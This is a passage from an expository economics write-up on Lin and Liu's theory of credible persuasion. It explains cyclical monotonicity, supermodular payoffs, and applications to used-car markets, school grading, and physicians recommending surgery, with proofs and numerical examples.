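The sender's payoff is strictly supermodular if the inequality is always strict. An outcome distribution is comonotone if higher states never receive lower actions than lower states do. By Lemma 1 in Lin and Liu, a version of a result of Rochet's, every comonotone outcome is cyclically monotone if the sender's payoff is supermodular. The converse also holds if the payoff is strictly supermodular, so in that case we only need to check that the outcome is comonotone and don't need to check cycles.

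Suppose a strictly supermodular sender's outcome is not comonotone. Then some higher state θ is paired with a lower action *a*′, and some lower state θ′ with a higher action *a*. If the sender swaps the two actions, the sender gains more in the higher state from moving up to *a* than is lost in the lower state from moving down to *a*′. The swap is profitable, so the outcome is not cyclically monotone.

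For the other direction, we start with a list of pairs from a comonotone outcome, ordered so that the states and the actions both run from lowest to highest, and shuffle the actions in any way. We can undo the shuffle through swaps that never lower the sender's total payoff. If the highest state doesn't have the highest action, we swap its action with that of the state that does. By supermodularity, the total does not fall. We then set the highest state aside, do the same for the next highest, and continue until every state has its original action back. The original total was therefore at least as high as the shuffled one, so no shuffle is profitable. Since every rotation is a shuffle, no rotation is profitable either.

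For example, let the sender's payoff be the state times the action, with states and actions numbered 1 to 3. If states 1, 2 and 3 get actions 2, 3 and 1, she receives 2 + 6 + 3 = 11. Swapping the actions of states 2 and 3 raises this to 2 + 2 + 9 = 13. Then swapping the actions of states 1 and 2 raises it to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and each state now has the action with its own number.

With ten states, each matched to its own action, nine comparisons between neighbouring states are enough to check credibility. The lemma still allows several neighbouring states to share an action, and one state to receive several actions, as when some weak students pass and others fail. But the sender cannot give a state a lower action than any state below it receives. If her payoff is supermodular but not strictly so, she may be indifferent to a swap, and outcomes that are not comonotone can then be stable too.

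If the sender's payoff is submodular, as the car seller's is, we can apply the lemma after reversing the order of the actions.

The college's payoff is not supermodular for any ordering of the types and jobs. If it were, any policy under which every swap lowered that payoff would be comonotone, and the lemma would rule out the profitable rotation. Similarly, Rochet found that when types differ in only one respect and higher types always value an extra unit more, his condition reduces to the rule that higher types never get less. That rule is not enough when types differ in several respects.

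Checking swaps can be enough even without such an order. Rochet cites a 2005 result by Saks and Yu that shows this for problems with finitely many outcomes and a convex set of types, meaning that any mixture of two types is also a possible type. The result does not apply to the college, which has only three types and no mixtures of them.

### Infinite sets and random responses

Theorem 1 assumes finitely many states, actions and messages, although there are infinitely many cases. The textbook chapter *Discrete Transport Problems* introduces cyclical monotonicity in this finite setting because the concept needs hardly any technical machinery there. If quality can be any number between 0 and 1, a deviation may no longer split into finite cycles.

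For instance, let states and actions both be points on a circle, with cases spread evenly around it. The policy gives each state the action a fixed distance further round. The sender gets 0 from that action, 1 from the action at the state's own point, and an infinite loss from any other. Giving every state the action at its own point is undetectable and profitable. But a case that changes action can avoid the infinite loss only by taking the action of the case one step behind it. If the step is an irrational fraction of the circle, repeating it never leads back to the first case. Any finite cycle of changes therefore gives some case an infinite loss, so the policy is cyclically monotone but not credible.

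Mathematicians exclude such cases with further assumptions. For example, *A land of monotone plenty, bis repetita* (2026) proves that a cyclically monotone plan with a finite total cost is optimal if the cost is continuous and the goods start and end in bounded regions. It then weakens the continuity assumption. Lin and Liu also gave a version of their theorem for infinite sets in a 2021 draft, which allows several receivers and lets the sender take actions of her own.

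They also assume that the receiver does not randomise. If he did, both his randomness and the check on frequencies could deter the sender.

A hypothetical variation on the car lot shows how this could work. Suppose the seller passes only the good cars, and the buyer can ask for an inspection before he decides. Each inspection costs her 0.4 and him nothing. If he buys every passed car without an inspection, she will pass bad cars instead, as we saw. If he has every passed car inspected, she has no reason to deviate, but she pays for 300 inspections on a lot of 1,000 cars.

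He can also toss a coin for each passed car and have only half of them inspected. Since he is sure that passed cars are good, he doesn't mind whether they are inspected. A passed good car now earns the seller 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 on average. If she swapped its message with that of a bad car, the good car would go unsold and be worth 1 to her. The bad car would sell for 2 half the time and cost her 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.8. Her total is 1.8 with or without the swap, so inspecting half the passed cars is just enough to keep her honest, and it halves the cost of inspections.

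When the receiver responds randomly, we can treat each random response as an extra action whose payoff is the average over the actions the receiver might take. Cyclical monotonicity then applies as before. The 2021 draft by Lin and Liu uses this approach, since an infinite set of actions can include every possible mixture.

Tossing a coin would not help on the original car lot, where the buyer can only buy or refuse. If he bought each passed car with probability one half, the seller would gain 0.5 from passing a good car and 1 from passing a bad one, so she would still rather pass the bad ones.

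## When is a check on frequencies as good for the sender as full commitment?

The car seller breaks her promise because she would rather keep good cars than bad ones. Suppose instead that an unsold car is worth nothing to her, whatever its quality. She still gets 2 for each sale, so her payoff depends only on how many cars she sells. If she must pass 600 cars out of 1,000 and the buyer buys every car that passes, she earns 1,200 whichever 600 she passes. She gains nothing from any undetectable deviation, so her best full-commitment policy is now credible.

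### When the state and the action don't interact

Lin and Liu state the general result as their Observation 1. Suppose the sender's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the action:

*v*(θ, *a*) = *f*(θ) + *w*(*a*).

Write λ(*m*) for the share of reports that carry message *m*. The sender's average payoff is then

Σ μ(θ) *f*(θ) + Σ λ(*m*) *w*(σ(*m*)),

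where the first sum runs over the states and the second over the messages. An undetectable deviation changes neither the shares of the states nor the shares of the messages, so both sums stay the same. Every policy is therefore credible, however the receiver responds, and every obedient outcome is stable.

We can set the price of each message equal to *w*(*a*), the sender's value from the action that follows it. Her net payoff in state θ is then *f*(θ) whichever message she sends, so she has no reason to prefer one to another.

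Only payoffs of this form make every policy credible. With any other payoff, there are two states and two actions that the sender would rather pair one way than the other. She would abandon a policy that paired them the way she likes less, although that policy may already violate obedience.

A check on frequencies is as good as full commitment mainly when the sender's payoff is state-independent, meaning that it depends only on the receiver's action. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has such a payoff because she values every conviction equally. If the judge can check that she incriminates exactly 60% of defendants, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in 60% of cases, the same as under full commitment, compared with none under cheap talk. Many persuasion models assume state-independent payoffs, and Lin and Liu conclude that in these models the sender only needs to publish her message distribution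 and commit to it.

The formula also covers some senders who care about the state. A prosecutor who dislikes crime might lose something for every guilty defendant who comes to court. If the loss is the same whether the defendant is convicted or acquitted, it gives her no reason to relabel anyone.

### Two actions and incentives that point the same way

The school does care which students it places, and its best full-commitment policy is credible too. Lin and Liu's Proposition 3 shows that in cases like this, where the receiver has two actions and both parties' payoffs are supermodular, at least one of the sender's best full-commitment outcomes is stable. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, all of them are.

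The proof uses a swapping argument from *Monotone Persuasion* (Mensch 2016). We start with any obedient outcome in which some higher states get the low action while some lower states get the high one. We choose a threshold state so that the number of cases above it with the low action equals the number below it with the high action, splitting the cases at the threshold if necessary. We then swap the actions of the two groups.

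Such a swap never lowers a supermodular sender's payoff, as we saw earlier. The receiver's payoff is supermodular too, so his gain from the high action never falls as the state rises. The swap moves the high action to better cases and the low action to worse ones, so he is at least as willing as before to take each action where it is now assigned. The new outcome is therefore obedient, and since it is also comonotone, it is stable.

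Applying the swap to one of the sender's best outcomes gives a stable outcome that is just as good for her. If her payoff is strictly supermodular, the swap would make her strictly better off unless the outcome was already comonotone. Since she can't do better than a best outcome, every best outcome must be comonotone.

The argument requires that the receiver have only two actions. The swap makes him more optimistic after the higher message, but this doesn't change his action if he is already taking the highest one. Mensch points out that a receiver with more actions may switch to a higher one, which the sender may not want.

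### Physicians in China

Lin and Liu apply Proposition 3 to Xiang's (2019) study of medical advice, *Physicians as Persuaders*, which used insurance claims from a Chinese city to estimate how physicians steer patients with neck arthritis towards surgery. The physician learns from tests how much a patient would benefit from surgery. The patient knows only the general distribution of benefits, what surgery would cost him and how the physician is paid. The physician cares about the patient but earns more from surgery than from drugs.

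In Xiang's model, the physician commits to a rule for recommending surgery. Her best rule is to recommend it to every patient whose benefit exceeds a cutoff. A patient who would benefit more from surgery is more willing to have it, and the physician is more willing to recommend it to him, so both payoffs are supermodular. The patient also chooses between just two treatments, so by Proposition 3 the physician doesn't need to commit to the rule as long as patients know how often she recommends surgery.

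Xiang makes the same point in defence of her model, and adds that some hospitals publish statistics on the treatments they recommend to patients with similar conditions. It matters that the patients are similar, because the physicians in her model adjust the cutoff to each patient's insurance and other characteristics. An overall surgery rate would not stop a physician from recommending more operations to well-insured patients and fewer to others. The claims data show what treatment patients received but not whether they knew these rates.

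There is some evidence that patients' scepticism restrains physicians. Xiang used her estimates to predict that surgery would rise by 18% for less insured patients and 23% for better insured ones if physicians received all of the hospital revenue they generated instead of 20%. When another region of China made this change in 2016, surgery in randomly selected departments rose by 21%. A version of the model without the obedience condition did not reproduce the actual change. This supports the assumption that patients discount biased advice, but it doesn't show whether they do so because they know the frequencies.

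### What the receiver gets

The check can give the sender as much as full commitment would without benefiting the receiver. When unsold cars are worth nothing to the seller, she earns 1.2 per car. The buyer earns 0, the same as with no information, though he would earn 0.3 with full information.

The same happens whenever the receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the high one in every state. If the receiver would take the low action without information, the sender adds cases to the message that recommends the high action until he is indifferent between the two actions. He then gains nothing, on average, from taking the high action in those cases, and in all the others he takes the low action, as he would have without information. If he would take the high action without information, she has no reason to tell him anything.

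He can gain if the sender doesn't always want the high action. Consider a made-up group of 100 patients who fall into five equal groups. The net value of surgery to a patient is 3, 1, −1, −2 or −4, depending on his group, and drug treatment is worth 0. The physician's payoff from operating is this net value plus the value of her fee. Without advice, patients refuse surgery, since its average value is −0.6. The table shows how many patients in each group she recommends for surgery under her best policy:

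| Net value to patient | Patients | Surgery if fee is worth 1.5 | Surgery if fee is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| −1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| −2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| −4 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Average payoff per patient | | 0.6 | 0 |

The physician's policy is credible with either fee. With the smaller fee, she cares enough about patients to stop recommending operations before they would start to refuse. Twenty patients have an operation they would have declined with full information, but on average patients gain 0.6 from her advice, compared with 0.8 under full information. With the larger fee, she would like to operate on everyone and stops only when patients are about to refuse, so they gain nothing from her advice.

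Xiang's estimates imply that 73% of the physicians in her study are in the second position, where obedience is the binding limit when they recommend surgery. In her model, these physicians' patients gain nothing on average from the advice. About 8% of all patients choose surgery, and nearly half of those would have declined it if they had known what the physician knew.

Better insurance makes patients easier to persuade because surgery costs them less. Xiang calculates that halving patients' share of the bill would raise the surgery rate by 10%, and that more misleading advice would account for a fifth of the rise. The lower bills alone would make patients 8% better off, but the extra unnecessary operations would cancel almost all of this gain.

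The receiver's share also depends on who sets the frequencies. An employer who could limit the school to passing 30% of its students would earn 0.3, because only strong students would pass. A buyer who imposed the same pass rate on the indifferent seller could not be sure that only good cars would pass, because the seller would not care which cars did.

### A seller who is almost indifferent

Her indifference also makes the result for state-independent payoffs fragile. Suppose an unsold good car is worth *r* to the seller and an unsold bad car is worth 0. The following calculation is ours, not Lin and Liu's.

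At *r* = 0, the seller can obtain 1.2 per car. At any *r* above 0, she gains 2 − *r* from selling a good car and 2 from selling a bad one, so she again prefers to sell the bad ones. As before, the buyer buys nothing, and the seller keeps the good cars, which are worth 0.3*r* to her when averaged over all cars on the lot.

| *r* | Full commitment | Best stable payoff | Most she could gain by deviating from her best policy |
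|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At *r* = 0.01, the seller can gain at most 0.003 per car by secretly failing all the good cars, which is 0.25% of what she earns by keeping her promise. But the buyer knows she is tempted and expects her to give in, so she loses 99.75% of her payoff.

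One could reply that something else would outweigh so small a temptation. The seller's policy never fails a good car, so every good car she fails clearly breaches it. If each breach lowers her payoff by at least 0.01, perhaps because she dislikes lying, she has no reason to deviate. A small risk of exposure would also deter her. Suppose an employee might reveal the scheme before any car is sold, and the buyer would then buy nothing. Failing all 300 good cars on a lot of 1,000 gains her 3 but puts sales of 1,200 at risk, so a 1 in 400 chance of exposure would be enough. Failing a single good car gains her only 0.01, so a chance of about 1 in 120,000 would be enough.

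I find this reply convincing for temptations as small as these, but it needs the check on frequencies. Without the check, the seller could pass a bad car without failing a good one and gain 2, so the disincentive to lie would have to be 2 instead of 0.01.

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, study how much a cost of deception can achieve on its own, with no check on frequencies. In their example, the state is 1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The sender always wants action 1, which is worth 1 to her, and the receiver takes it if he believes state 1 is at least as likely as state 0. The sender incurs a cost if she sends a message other than the one the receiver expects in that state. The cost grows with the distance between the belief she induces and the belief the expected message would have induced.

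If the sender loses nothing by deceiving the receiver, she gets 0. If she loses exactly the difference between the two beliefs, she can credibly reveal the state and get 1/3. She gets 2/3, her full-commitment payoff, if and only if she loses at least 1 from each deception, which is the whole value of the action she wants.

Eilat and Neeman prove that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, her best achievable payoff changes continuously with the cost of deception. They also cite work by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin on a sender who commissions a study and can sometimes influence its report. Her payoff can drop suddenly as the chance that she can influence the report rises.

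In the car-lot example, an aversion to lying moves the sudden drop in the seller's payoff but doesn't remove it. If failing a good car in breach of the policy lowers her payoff by *k*, she can still obtain 1.2 as long as *r* is no greater than *k*. Once *r* exceeds *k*, she again gets only 0.3*r*. The buyer therefore has to know that *k* is at least as large as *r*, even if both are tiny.

The direction of a small preference can matter more than its size. At *r* = −0.01, the seller would slightly rather be left with bad cars than good ones, perhaps because good cars cost more to insure. Her payoff is then strictly supermodular, and keeping her promise is strictly better for her than any undetectable deviation that changes which cars she sells. A prosecutor who would slightly rather convict the guilty than the innocent is in the same position, and the judge can rely on her more safely than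 on a prosecutor who doesn't care which of them she convicts.

With more than two actions, even a small preference in the receiver's favour can hurt the sender. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) shows that for some senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's estimate of the state, every optimal policy leads him to a higher estimate in some lower states than in some higher ones. If we treat his estimate as his action, such a policy is credible by Observation 1. But if the sender had even a slight strict preference for higher estimates in higher states, she would swap the messages sent in those states. She would then be limited to a comonotone outcome, and the paper's results imply that her payoff would fall by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the preference does.

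## When does credibility rule out all useful information?

A sender who can offer only comonotone outcomes may still give the receiver useful information, as the school does. Her reports become useless when the receiver wants the opposite matching of actions to states. Lin and Liu prove (Proposition 1) that if the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular, every stable outcome is a no-information outcome.

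An invented example shows why. A haulage firm knows how risky each of its lorries is and reports on them to an insurer, which gives each lorry basic or full cover at fixed premiums. A third of the lorries are safe, a third are average and a third are risky. The table shows what each side gains if a lorry gets full cover instead of basic cover:

| | Firm | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | −1 |
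| Risky | 3 | −3 |

Without reports, the insurer gives every lorry basic cover, because full cover would lose it 2/3 per lorry on average. The firm gains most from full cover on its riskiest lorries, so a credible policy must give those lorries full cover first. The insurer would lose 3 per lorry by fully covering only the risky third, 2 per lorry by adding the average third, and 2/3 per lorry by covering the whole fleet. However many lorries the firm recommends for full cover, the insurer would lose at least 2/3 per lorry on average, so it keeps them all on basic cover.

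### The proof

The general proof allows any number of actions. Suppose a stable outcome has two actions in use, a lower one *a*₁ and a higher one *a*₂. Let *d*(θ) be what the receiver gains in state θ by taking the higher one:

*d*(θ) = *u*(θ, *a*₂) − *u*(θ, *a*₁).

Because the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, the outcome must be comonotone, so every state paired with *a*₂ is at least as high as every state paired with *a*₁.

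The receiver's payoff is submodular, so *d* never rises with the state. Its value in any state paired with *a*₂ is therefore at most its value in any state paired with *a*₁, and the same goes for the averages:

average of *d* where he takes *a*₂ ≤ average of *d* where he takes *a*₁.

Obedience requires the reverse. The receiver is willing to take *a*₂ only if *d* averages at least 0 over the cases assigned to it, and *a*₁ only if *d* averages at most 0 over the cases assigned to *a*₁. Since no value of *d* in the first group exceeds any value in the second, both averages must be exactly 0, and so must every value.

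The receiver is therefore indifferent between *a*₁ and *a*₂ in every state where either occurs. If a third action is also used, he is indifferent between it and each of the other two in the states where it occurs, by the same argument, so he is indifferent between *a*₁ and *a*₂ there as well. Some action is taken in every state, so *a*₁ and *a*₂ give him the same payoff in all states.

Lin and Liu assume that no two actions are duplicates of this kind, so only one action can be in use. By obedience, that action is the best one given the prior, which completes the proof.

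They acknowledge that this assumption loses some generality. Suppose the car buyer returns the keys of each car he refuses to one of two desks. He doesn't care which, but the seller would like the keys of good cars at the front desk. Her messages could influence which desk he uses, so the outcome would no longer count as a no-information outcome, but he would still gain nothing. Duplicate actions give him the same payoff in every state, so he gets what he would get from always taking one of them. Summing the obedience conditions shows that no other fixed action would give him a higher payoff.

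The sender's payoff has to be strictly supermodular, because a state-independent payoff is weakly supermodular and makes every policy credible.

### Agreement about good cars is not enough

Proposition 1 applies to the car lot, even though the seller's payoff is submodular and the buyer's is supermodular, the reverse of what the proposition assumes. The order of the states is only a labelling, and reversing it turns a supermodular payoff into a submodular one and vice versa. If we rank good cars below bad ones, the seller's gain from a sale rises with the state, from 1 to 2, while the buyer's gain falls from 1 to −1. The two parties' gains therefore only need to move in opposite directions as the state changes.

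The seller and the buyer would both rather see a good car sold than unsold, but this agreement doesn't help them. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, make the same point in a different setting. Their sender publicly commits to an experiment, sees the result in private and can then report whatever she likes. There are two states, 0 and 1, and a party's marginal incentive for an action is the party's payoff from it in state 1 minus that in state 0. If the two parties' marginal incentives rank the actions in opposite orders, the sender conveys no information, even if both parties have the same preferences over actions in one of the states.

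A short calculation shows the reason. Suppose the experiment leaves the sender with a probability of either μ or some higher μ′ that the state is 1, and that honest reports lead to action *a* in the first case and *a*′ in the second. Write *m* for her marginal incentive. She reports honestly only if she prefers *a* at μ and *a*′ at μ′, and adding up these two conditions gives

(μ′ − μ)(*m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*)) ≥ 0.

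The receiver must also prefer *a* at μ and *a*′ at μ′, so the same inequality holds for his marginal incentive. Therefore, neither party's marginal incentive can be lower for *a*′ than for *a*, which is impossible if they rank the two actions in opposite orders.

Neither model is a special case of the other. Lyu and Suen's sender must be willing to report each individual result honestly, whereas Lin and Liu's sender weighs a gain in one state against a loss in another. Lyu and Suen also let the receiver randomise, and show that this doesn't help when marginal incentives are opposed.

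### When buyers set the price

So far every car has sold at the same fixed price. If prices were flexible, the seller could earn more from a car that she honestly labels as good. Lin and Liu examine whether this would solve her problem, using a version of the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for lemons, or bad cars. Akerlof showed that when buyers can't recognise lemons, good cars may go unsold even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

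In Lin and Liu's version, a car is worth θ to the seller and *v*(θ) to each of two buyers, where θ is between 0 and 1. *v*(θ) rises with θ and always exceeds θ, so every sale creates value. The average of *v*(θ) over all cars is below 1.

The seller sends a public message about each car. She then names an ask price, and each buyer bids at the same time. If the higher bid is at least the ask price, the higher bidder gets the car and pays his bid, with ties broken evenly. Otherwise, the seller keeps the car.

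The seller's ask determines whether a sale happens but doesn't affect the price. So she can never do better than to ask exactly θ, and Lin and Liu consider only equilibria in which she does this. If *p*(*m*) is the higher bid after message *m*, she sells when *p*(*m*) is at least θ, and her payoff is the larger of *p*(*m*) and θ.

The buyers know that she will keep any car worth more to her than their bid. In equilibrium, the higher bid must satisfy

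*p*(*m*) = average of *v*(θ) over the cars with message *m* and θ ≤ *p*(*m*).

If the price were above this average, the winning buyer would lose money on average, and if it were below, at least one buyer could profit by bidding slightly more. Competition therefore leaves the buyers with no profit on average, and the seller gets the whole gain from trade.

### An example with two kinds of car

The numbers in this example are ours, not Lin and Liu's. Half the cars are worth 0.2 to the seller and half are worth 0.8. Buyers value each car 0.1 higher, at 0.3 and 0.9.

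If the seller says nothing, buyers expect only bad cars to sell and bid 0.3. The average car is worth 0.6 to them, but the seller would keep every good car at that price. If she reveals the quality of every car, buyers bid 0.3 for bad cars and 0.9 for good ones, and every car sells.

| | Silence | Full disclosure | Full disclosure with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's payoff from a bad car | 0.3 (sold) | 0.3 (sold) | 0.9 (sold) |
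| Seller's payoff from a good car | 0.8 (kept) | 0.9 (sold) | 0.8 (kept) |
| Seller's average payoff | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Buyers' average payoff | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

With full commitment, the seller would choose full disclosure or another policy under which every car sells. She can't average more than 0.60 per car, because that is the cars' average value to buyers. But full disclosure is not credible, because she can swap all the labels without changing how common each one is. The bad cars then sell for 0.9. Buyers bid only 0.3 for the good ones, so she keeps them, and her average payoff rises to 0.85.

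A vaguer report that leads to good cars being sold is not credible either. Buyers bid at least 0.8 after a message only if at least five sixths of the cars with that message are good. Since half of all cars are good, some other message must have a smaller share of good cars, and the bid after that message is 0.3. Suppose the seller swaps the messages of a good car from the first group and a bad car from the second. The bad car now sells for what the good car would have fetched, and she keeps the good car, worth 0.8 to her, instead of selling the bad one for 0.3. She gains 0.5 from the swap. So no credible policy sells any good cars, and every credible policy gives her a payoff of exactly 0.55.

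### Why silence does at least as well

Lin and Liu (Proposition 4) extend this to any mix of cars by showing that no credible policy gives the seller more than the best equilibrium without disclosure.

The first part of the proof shows that one threshold decides which cars sell, whatever message they carry. Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many messages, and let τ be the lowest bid that follows any of them. Now take a message with a higher bid *p*, and suppose it includes a car worth more than τ to the seller. Call that car's value θ. Some car with the lowest bid sells for τ, because the price condition requires a sale at every bid. If the seller swaps the messages of these two cars, the second car sells for *p*. The first gets a bid of only τ, so she keeps it and has θ. Her payoffs from the two cars are:

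- before the swap, τ plus the larger of *p* and θ
- after the swap, *p* + θ

The swap raises her payoff by min(*p*, θ) − τ, which is positive. A credible policy therefore never assigns a car she values above τ to a message with a bid above τ. Those cars get only messages with a bid of τ, so she keeps them and sells all the others.

The second part compares this policy with silence. Let φ(*x*) be the average value to buyers of all cars worth at most *x* to the seller. Under each message, the cars that sell are worth to buyers, on average, the price they pay, which is at least τ. Averaging over all messages gives φ(τ) ≥ τ. At the top of the range, φ(1) < 1.

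On a graph, φ thus starts on or above the diagonal at τ and ends below it at 1. Because φ never falls as *x* rises, any jumps are upward, and φ must meet the diagonal before going below it. So there is a price *p*⁰ ≥ τ at which φ(*p*⁰) = *p*⁰. Lin and Liu derive this from Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees such a point for increasing functions.

If there are several such prices, we take the highest. When the seller stays silent, both buyers can bid this price in equilibrium, because a buyer who bid more would pay more than the cars he could get are worth. Every car that sold under the policy still sells, and others may too. The buyers break even with or without the policy, so the seller gains *v*(θ) − θ from each additional sale. In the example, τ and *p*⁰ are both 0.3, so silence and a credible policy give her the same payoff.

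### Information that is credible but useless

Proposition 4 limits what the seller can earn, but it doesn't rule out every informative report. Suppose half her cars are worth 0.1 to her and 0.4 to buyers, and the other half are worth 0.2 to her and 0.6 to buyers (again our own numbers). Buyers bid 0.5 for every car if she stays silent, and 0.4 or 0.6 if she reveals quality, so every car sells in both cases. Full disclosure is credible because swapping the labels on a worse car and a better one would still bring her 1.0 from the pair. But she earns an average of 0.5 per car whether or not she discloses.

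The seller's payoff explains both examples. She gets the larger of θ and the bid, so she gains nothing from a higher bid on a car she will keep anyway. As long as every car sells, her payoff is the bid, and she doesn't care which cars get the higher bids. Her incentives oppose the buyers' only when a lower bid would make her keep a car, and those are the cases where honest reports could have increased trade.

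In their 2021 draft, Lin and Liu also model a regulator who uses a stress test to persuade two large investors to leave their money in a bank. They find that the test loses its credibility if a liquidity crisis would be very harmful to society. This makes sense if a run does the most damage at weak banks, since the regulator would then gain the most by passing the banks that investors have the most reason to leave.

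### Why dealers offer warranties and schools give grades

Lin and Liu also use their results to explain why schools inform employers through their own grades, while car dealers rely on warranties and outside certification. They argue that a dealer's own ratings can't be credible because of adverse selection, meaning that the owners of good cars are the least eager to sell. They offer no data on this comparison, so the strength of their explanation depends on how well their assumptions fit the two industries.

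The assumption about dealers seems reasonable, because a dealer who fails to sell a good car to one buyer can usually sell it elsewhere for more than he could get for a bad one. The assumption about schools is less plausible. In the example, a student whom the employer turns down is worth nothing to the school, but a strong student may well find another job. If that job is worth 1.5 to the school, the school gains only 0.5 by passing a strong student and 1 by passing a weak one. Its incentives would then oppose the employer's, and by Proposition 1 its grades would be useless to him.

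Lin and Liu's model provides another possible explanation. Used-car buyers, unlike many employers, seldom see how often each rating is given, and without that check even the school could not persuade anyone. Buyers might therefore ignore dealers' ratings even if dealers had the same incentives as a school.

Repeated dealings could matter too. In *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley study a sender who faces one receiver after another and whose only source of credibility is a public record of her past accuracy. A record made up of coarse summary statistics can sustain any communication she prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including her full-commitment policy. Employers who hire from the same school every year can learn how well its grades predict performance, but most people buy cars too rarely to learn much about one dealer.

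Warranties also insure the buyer against repair costs, so a dealer might offer one even if the buyer believed her ratings. A school could hardly offer a warranty on a graduate, whose performance depends partly on the employer. Education also has outside certification, such as the licensing exams that doctors and lawyers must pass.

Outside certification fits Lin and Liu's explanation in one respect, because an inspector who earns a flat fee per car has no stake in which cars pass and so no reason to relabel them. But buyers would have other information besides his reports. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) studies a designer who chooses a public signal about quality in a competitive market where better goods cost more to produce. Sellers' decisions to trade also reveal something about quality, which limits the beliefs the designer can bring about.

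Comparing sales agents with dealers would test this explanation. An agent who sells cars for their owners at a flat commission earns nothing from an unsold car, whatever its quality, so any rating policy would be credible for her if buyers could see how often she gives each rating. If dealers' ratings are worthless because of adverse selection, buyers should trust such an agent's ratings more than those of a dealer who owns her cars and publishes the same rating frequencies.

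## How much persuasion survives in the cases between?

When both parties' payoffs are supermodular and the receiver has two actions, the sender loses nothing by being bound only to her message frequencies. If he has more actions, she can lose part of what persuasion would earn her, or all of it. Lin and Liu give an example of a total loss, in which the high state has probability 0.6 and the receiver has four actions:

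| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, high state | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender, low state | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Receiver, high state | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Receiver, low state | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both payoffs are strictly supermodular. The receiver takes action 1 if he gives the high state a probability below 1/4, action 2 between 1/4 and 1/2, action 3 between 1/2 and 3/4, and action 4 above that. When he is indifferent, we assume he takes the action the sender prefers. The sender likes the two middle actions, which he takes only when he is unsure of the state. If she says nothing, he takes action 3 and she earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

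With full commitment she can earn 0.8375. Her best policy leaves him with a belief of 1/4 in 30% of cases and 3/4 in the other 70%:

| | Action 2 | Action 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High state | 7.5% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Low state | 22.5% | 17.5% | 40% |

This policy is not credible, because the sender gains by swapping the messages of a high-state case that gets action 2 and a low-state case that gets action 3. Each swap raises her total payoff from the two cases from 1.25 to 1.75. If she makes every such swap, she earns 0.875 per case, and the receiver's payoff also rises, from 0.75 to 0.78. Unlike the car seller, who was tempted to make her reports less accurate than she had promised, this sender is tempted to make hers more accurate. Once the receiver expects the swaps, he knows the first message always means the low state and the second means the high state with probability 6/7. He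 responds with actions 1 and 4, and the sender's payoff drops to −0.1.

The sender's best stable payoff is 0.8, the same as from silence. Because her payoff is strictly supermodular, a stable outcome must be comonotone, so any two actions in use can have at most one state in common. With only two states, at most one action can occur in both. To beat silence, the sender would need both action 2 and action 3, but the receiver takes each of them only after a message that leaves him unsure of the state, so both actions would have to occur in both states.

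### Three conditions that guarantee a gain

Lin and Liu's Proposition 2 gives three conditions under which some stable outcome gives the sender a higher payoff than silence. All three assume that both payoffs are supermodular.

The first applies to a sender who, like the school, prefers the highest action in every state. If she would gain from persuasion under full commitment, she also gains when she can commit only to her message frequencies. The proof splits the receiver's prior into two beliefs, one very close to the prior. Let *a*° be the action he takes without information, *a*⁺ the highest action and θ⁺ the highest state. The actions *a*° and *a*⁺ must differ, because otherwise she would already get her favourite action in every case. She sends one message in a small share ε of all cases, all with state θ⁺, and a second message in all other cases.

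The receiver answers the first message with *a*⁺. Lin and Liu leave out actions that are never his best, so some belief makes *a*⁺ best for him. His gain from taking *a*⁺ instead of any other action is largest in the highest state, so *a*⁺ must also be best there. After the second message he still takes *a*°. It was strictly his best action under the prior, and removing a few cases does not change that. Only cases in the highest state get the higher action, so the outcome is comonotone and therefore credible. The sender's payoff rises by

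ε [ *v*(θ⁺, *a*⁺) − *v*(θ⁺, *a*°) ].

The result holds for almost every prior. The exceptions are priors at which the receiver is exactly indifferent between two actions, because setting aside even a few of the best cases could then lead him to choose a lower action in all the others.

The second condition is that the sender's favourite action is the highest one in the highest state and the lowest one in the lowest state. Lin and Liu give the example of a doctor and a patient who both favour aggressive treatment if the illness is severe and no treatment if the patient is healthy, but may disagree about cases in between. The action the receiver takes without information cannot be both the highest and the lowest, so the sender can split off a few cases from one of the extreme states. This again works for almost every prior.

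The third condition is that the sender prefers full revelation to revealing nothing. When the receiver's payoff is supermodular, his best action rises with the state, so full revelation gives a comonotone outcome, though this may require some swaps between actions he likes equally well.

A standard example is a receiver who wants his action to equal the state θ and a sender who wants it to equal θ + *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. The sender loses *b*² per case if she fully reveals the state and *b*² plus the variance of the state if she stays silent, so she prefers revelation however large the bias *b* is. Full revelation is also her best policy under full commitment, because any uncertainty she leaves adds to her loss. She would like to inflate every report, but because the frequency of each report is fixed, she can raise one only by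 lowering another. Under cheap talk, a large enough bias would prevent all communication.

The four-action example fails all three conditions. The sender prefers action 3 to action 4 in the high state and action 2 to action 1 in the low state, and her payoff from full revelation is 0.

### Computing the best stable outcome

Proposition 2 guarantees a gain but doesn't give its size. The following method for finding the sender's best stable payoff is ours, not Lin and Liu's.

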